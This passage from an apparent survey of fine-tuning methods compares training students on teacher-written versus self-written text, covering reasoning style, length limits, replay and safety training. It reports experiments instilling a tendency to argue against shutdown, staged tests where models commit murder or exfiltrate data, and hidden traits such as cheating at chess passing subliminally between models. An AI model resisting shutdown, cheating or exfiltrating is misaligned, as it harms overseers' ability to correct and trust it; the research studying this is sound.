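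A teacher can also start from the student's draft, which preserves the order of its ideas as well as its phrasing. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents, then tested it on a similar benchmark it had not trained on. The student answered 51.6% of the new questions correctly before training. Its accuracy rose to 68.6% when a rewriting model had revised the student's drafts for training, but fell to 48.3% when the rewriting model had written the reasoning without seeing them. The gap was only three points on the training benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed most of the difference.

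### New reasoning for the teacher's answer

TESSY changes the wording of the reasoning and has the student write the final answer. In October 2026, Wang proposed keeping the teacher's answer and replacing its reasoning instead, for use with commercial models that return an answer with little or none of their reasoning.

Wang's method, TraceForge, fine-tunes a Qwen model on 10,000 conversations by Qwen3.8-Max to reconstruct the missing reasoning from a question and its answer. A second model learns to distinguish real reasoning traces from generated ones. The first model is trained to produce traces that the second classifies as real, and the second then picks the one it rates most likely to be real from several candidates.

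Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 programming examples with Claude Fable 5's answers. One set kept the teacher's own traces, and the other replaced them with generated ones.

| Reasoning traces | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's own | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Generated in the Qwen family's style | 68.29 | 59.52 |

The evidence is weak. Wang is the only author, promotes a data service based on the method, and trained each student once. Scores also swung widely during training. At the second of five checkpoints, training on the teacher's own traces gave the higher HumanEval+ score, 66.46 to 56.10. The lead for generated traces on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint.

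The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of style, as Wang acknowledges. The generator writes new reasoning that leads to a known answer, so the two sets can differ in ideas, length and level of detail as well as wording. The generated traces could be better because they explain the answer more directly.

### Words that may do more than connect

TESSY assumes that a program can separate style from capability, but some of the phrases its instructions count as style, such as "but if" and "I think", may affect the reasoning. In the palindrome example, "Alternatively" leads the trace to a second approach, without which the solution would fail, so the model that writes this word also determines when the trace changes approach.

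Kim and colleagues found that training on traces with less expressed doubt can reduce accuracy. Other researchers have blocked words that express doubt while a model is answering. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) identified words that were more common in wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively". They then suppressed these words in three reasoning models and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

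| Model | Normal | Words suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2 | 71.2 |

The first two models lost about four points, which suggests that the words help a model recover from mistakes even though they appear more often when it fails. But the suppressed words also included "if" and "in", so some of the loss may come from suppressing ordinary words.

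The third model, s1.1-32B, is a student trained on only about 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. It wrote "wait" before reaching an answer about 1.5 times as often as the first model, which DeepSeek had trained on roughly 800,000 examples. But its "wait" was only about a quarter as likely to come before a sharp rise in the probability of the correct answer, so a student can evidently copy the word from a teacher without learning when to use it.

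*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) likewise reports that suppressing words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" reduces accuracy, while suppressing other tokens has little effect. Two other papers found less harm. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a penalty on "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words shortened MATH-500 answers by about 1,000 tokens each with almost no loss of accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that blocks such words and keeps accuracy acceptable.

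The difficulty of the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Strong reasoning models solve most of MATH-500, so they have fewer mistakes to recover from there, while Hwang and colleagues also tested harder mathematics and science questions. Blocking the word "wait" also may not stop a model from checking its work, since it may do so in other words.

Ordinary training may also change style more than content. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) compared a student with its pretrained-only version and found that post-training changed its predictions about four times as much at style-related positions as at mathematical ones. If the same training also taught the student to reason, some of that skill may lie in its choice of connecting words. A simpler explanation is that style has more room to change, since there are many ways to connect two steps but usually only one correct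 number.

TESSY can work without a clean division. When Huang and colleagues trained the boundary predictors on 500 passages instead of 100,000, the student's scores fell by only one to three points and stayed well above the starting model's. The method may succeed because the student writes the words that control its reasoning, and so keeps its habits of checking and changing course. In that case, TESSY would be a poor way to teach a student to check its work better, because the training text never shows where the teacher would write "wait". A developer could test this explanation by having the teacher write those words and the student write the other style tokens.

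### Length limits

The student usually writes the marker that ends the trace, so it also controls when the reasoning stops. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, the traces were on average 7,594 tokens shorter than the teacher's own and also shorter than those Qwen3-8B wrote alone.

Shorter traces have an advantage when a test limits length, so the limit can change which data looks better. On OJBench, answers written by the two models together scored 10.99 points higher than those written by the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, alone at a limit of 40,000 tokens. The gap shrank to 6.04 points when the teacher had a limit of 48,000, and at 64,000 the teacher was slightly ahead.

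Students may inherit this difference, so TESSY's advantage over the teacher's answers may come partly from students learning to finish within the test's length limit. Length can't explain all of the improvement over the starting model, because training on Qwen3-8B's own fairly short answers produced almost no gain.

A higher limit wouldn't fix every unfinished answer either. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that a student with 1.5 billion weights often got stuck repeating itself after training on long DeepSeek traces, and that this repetition accounted for more than 60% of its wrong answers. To separate the effects of style and length, a developer could train one student on TESSY's traces and another on teacher traces of the same length, then test both at several limits.

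## Teaching behaviour with another model's text

Developers also use SFT to teach a model conduct, such as refusing to help with crimes. Labels close to the student's own writing barely change the student, because it would have written such text anyway. A stronger model may write clearer examples, but training on them can make the student lose some of its abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy measured both effects in their experiment with rewritten reasoning.

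### Stronger traits and weaker reasoning

They gave Qwen3.5-4B one of two traits, concern for animal welfare or a tendency to argue against its own shutdown. Developers would not want the second trait, but researchers build models with known faults to check whether tests can detect those faults. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, first answered about 500 questions for each trait, following a short description of the trait. Then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrote each answer to spell out the reasons behind it.

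Before training, the student scored between 72.7% and 74.2% on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% with the animal-welfare data and 68.9% with the self-preservation data. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or by Sonnet-5, a stronger model from Anthropic, lowered its score to between 57.1% and 60.4%. With rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, from the student's family, it scored 67.5% and 69.4%. The lower the probability the student assigned to a writer's text, the lower it scored after training on that text.

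The traits showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-4.1's rewrites instilling both more strongly than the student's own. Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites gave mixed results. A judge model rated the student's concern for animals at 1.65 out of 5 after training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites and 2.03 after training on GPT-4.1's. To measure self-preservation, an auditing model questioned the student in 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement and scored it from 1 to 10. The student scored 7.6 after training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites, about the same as after training on its own (7.7).

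Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than the student, so its weaker result on animal welfare suggests that the student's poor writing isn't the whole reason for the trade-off. Training on familiar text may change the student less. But the sources of the training text differ in many ways, and de la Fuente and Conmy did not vary familiarity alone.

The reasons in a label also affect how widely a behaviour spreads. In a simpler experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training solution opened with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the share rose to 94.5%. An opening sentence that never mentioned boxes also raised the share, to 62.5%. They can't explain this increase, but it means the content of the reason accounts for only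 part of the effect. Still, a teacher may be valuable partly because it states reasons well, and the reasoning is also the part of the label that caused the harm in the rewriting experiment.

### Mixing in the student's own answers

De la Fuente and Conmy avoided most of this trade-off when they trained Qwen3-32B on Claude Opus's answers. Those answers applied a philosophy of impermanence, intended to make a model less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. Adding the student's own everyday answers to the training data, a form of replay, preserved its GPQA score. They then tested the student in staged scenarios where it could commit murder or exfiltrate information (secretly send it out), and averaged the two rates. The table also shows how the behaviour changed.

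| Training data | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude Opus's answers | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Answers about the philosophy written by the student | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus's answers, mixed with the student's everyday answers | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus's answers first, the student's everyday answers afterwards | 71.2 | 41.0 |

Replay from the start kept both the ability and the behaviour, on average over three training runs. Replay added afterwards restored the ability but erased the behaviour, probably because the later stage contains no examples of the behaviour, so training only pulls the student back towards the starting model. The last row comes from an earlier series of runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

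The student did worse on both measures when it trained on its own answers about the philosophy than when it trained on Claude Opus's answers with replay. At least in this case, it was better to take examples of the new behaviour from the stronger model and ordinary text from the student.

Claude Sonnet's everyday answers kept misbehaviour near zero, although they had failed to preserve accuracy. Replay with the student's own answers also worked when de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the student's weights. It raised GPQA accuracy from 50.5% to 65.2%, while misbehaviour rose only from 1.3% to 4.8%.

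Combining replay with another remedy, leaving the least likely 5% of Claude Opus's tokens out of the loss, was less successful. The misbehaviour rate was 14.0% with both remedies, compared with 4.3% when those tokens were left out without replay. Some of those tokens probably help to teach the behaviour, and the student needs more of them when replay is also keeping it near its starting point.

GPQA is a narrow measure of what replay preserves. The version used here has only 198 questions, all in science. De la Fuente and Conmy also did not test reasoning on prompts related to the trained behaviour, where replay may protect the student least. The misbehaviour rates they report vary between test sessions. In one case, a gap of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they tested both models in the same session. This variation is far too small to explain the difference between 4% and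 41%, but it may explain smaller differences.

Replay has also worked when the aim was to teach facts. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on 9,600 short questions and answers about technical or biomedical documents. Without replay, the models began to answer everything briefly. Their typical response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and their scores fell on every test that required a written answer.

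To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had each starting model answer 9,600 general instructions once. They then trained on the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the SFT loss on the new answers, $L_{\text{replay}}$ measures how far the student has moved from the starting model on the replayed text, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The table compares kinds of replay, with results averaged over three models and two subjects.

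| Text used for replay | Average drop on five general tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | 20.6 |
| Text the starting model wrote without a prompt | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 7.5 |
| The starting model's answers to the same instructions | 3.1 |
| The same answers, matching the starting model's full probabilities | 2.4 |

The students learned almost the same number of facts in every case. The dataset's answers, which the students had not written, removed most of the forgetting here, whereas Claude Sonnet's answers restored none of Qwen3-32B's accuracy. But the problems were different. The factual training had mainly made the students too brief, which almost any full-length answer corrects, whereas Claude Sonnet's long reasoning traces gave Qwen3-32B more practice in another model's way of reasoning. Shi and colleagues did not test whether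 replay preserves safety behaviour.

### Behaviour lost in later training

Developers often train a model further after teaching it how to behave. To see what behaviour survives further training, de la Fuente and Conmy took two published versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on the philosophy of impermanence. One had learned it only through SFT on Claude's answers. The other had first been trained on documents about it, a step called midtraining. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on the student's own answers to everyday prompts.

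Accuracy on GPQA recovered in both models, but misbehaviour returned. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its behavioural improvement, and the one with midtraining had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Values taught by SFT may be as shallow as the copied reasoning style in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, since training on the student's own text undid both.

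OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives less reason to rely on midtraining. In a model about the size of o4-mini, midtraining on documents about alignment changed behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents, but made no difference in tests where the model acted as an agent. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the midtraining. So midtraining may slow the loss of a behaviour during ordinary SFT without protecting it in other kinds of training.

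### Models that write their own alignment data

Developers have long used a model's own text to teach it behaviour. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised and revised its answers according to written principles, and the revisions were used as labels for SFT. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), a model reasoned about requests with a safety policy in its prompt, and SFT then taught it to reason that way without seeing the policy. More recent experiments compare training on a model's own text with training on another model's.

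In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) started with reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests. They told the student model that a request was harmful and instructed it to refuse, collected its reasoning and answer, and discarded any response that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. The student also answered harmless requests in the usual way. They then used SFT to train it on both sets, leaving out the instruction to refuse.

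The table compares this with SafeChain, which uses the same prompts but takes its labels from DeepSeek-R1. Safety failures are the average of four rates, three for harmful responses and one for refusals of harmless requests.

| Student | Labels | Safety failures | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None (starting model) | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | DeepSeek-R1's | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | The student's own | 29.7 | 44.0 |
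| Qwen3-8B | None (starting model) | 19.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1's | 29.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | The student's own | 4.5 | 78.4 |

Here the student's own labels taught the behaviour better than the stronger model's, unlike in the animal-welfare experiment. This is probably partly because these students could already refuse and only had to learn to do it more often. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this, so it may not work for a model without earlier safety training. The instruction to refuse was also essential. When they kept only the safe answers that Qwen3-8B gave without it, safety failures stayed at 21.3%, because nearly all the remaining examples were answers to requests the student already handled well.

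The safety scores probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, since versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data and judged most of the test answers. Training on more familiar text also didn't consistently lead to better reasoning scores. Qwen3-8B's reasoning improved slightly more with DeepSeek-R1's labels than with its own. For Qwen3-1.7B, another set of teacher-written labels had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for the model's own labels, yet training on either set hardly changed its reasoning score. That teacher-written set has only 1,000 examples, which may be too few to do much harm.

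Lee and colleagues also trained two small models from different families on each other's safety data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points after training on data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The two models are similar in size, but the DeepSeek model is worse at reasoning, so part of the drop could come from imitating a weaker model.

A student can also rewrite safety data that another model produced. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with s1.1-7B, whose average reasoning score was 57.8 before safety training. Training on a set of very short refusals lowered the score to 18.5. Training on the student's rewrites of the same set lowered it only to 48.7, though the share of safe answers was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original set. The benefit was much smaller for a dataset with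 fuller reasoning, where rewriting raised the score from 40.7 to 44.1. Rewriting may therefore have helped the first dataset mainly by adding reasoning to refusals that had almost none.

### Traits hidden in a model's own text

Familiar text can also teach a student things that readers can't see in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. This worked when the teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when they came from different models.

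Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a consistent direction. They measure this direction as

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $x$ is a prompt, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are instructions with and without the trait. The shift makes the model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those number patterns by learning the same shift, and the preference for cats comes with it. In another model, the same number patterns correspond to a different shift, so the preference doesn't transfer.

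When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The explanation also predicts which traits transfer. For four of sixteen animals, adding the direction to the model's activations never made the model name the animal, and neither did training on the numbers.

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on how many weights LoRA added and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

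More complex traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary chat requests unrelated to letters or spelling. A student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on those answers. There was no improvement when the answers came from the same model without the counting training, or when the student came from a different model family than the teacher.

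In another of their experiments, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. They were trained to match the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. All the students used LoRA, so the results don't resolve Nief and colleagues' objection. None of the students fully matched its teacher.

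These findings suggest a risk in using on-model labels. If a developer's model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to cheat, training the next version on its answers could help preserve that fault, even when the prompts are unrelated to it, and reading the answers would not reveal it. A teacher from the same family but with different starting weights, as Qwen3.6-27B is for Qwen3.5-4B, might produce text fairly similar to the student's own with less of this risk. The experiments on subliminal learning mostly did not test such pairs.

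A student trained only on text it has just written can still pick up a hidden preference if a related model grades that text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden preference scored a student's own outputs, and the student picked up the preference from the scores alone. The researchers detected no such transfer from judges built on a different model.
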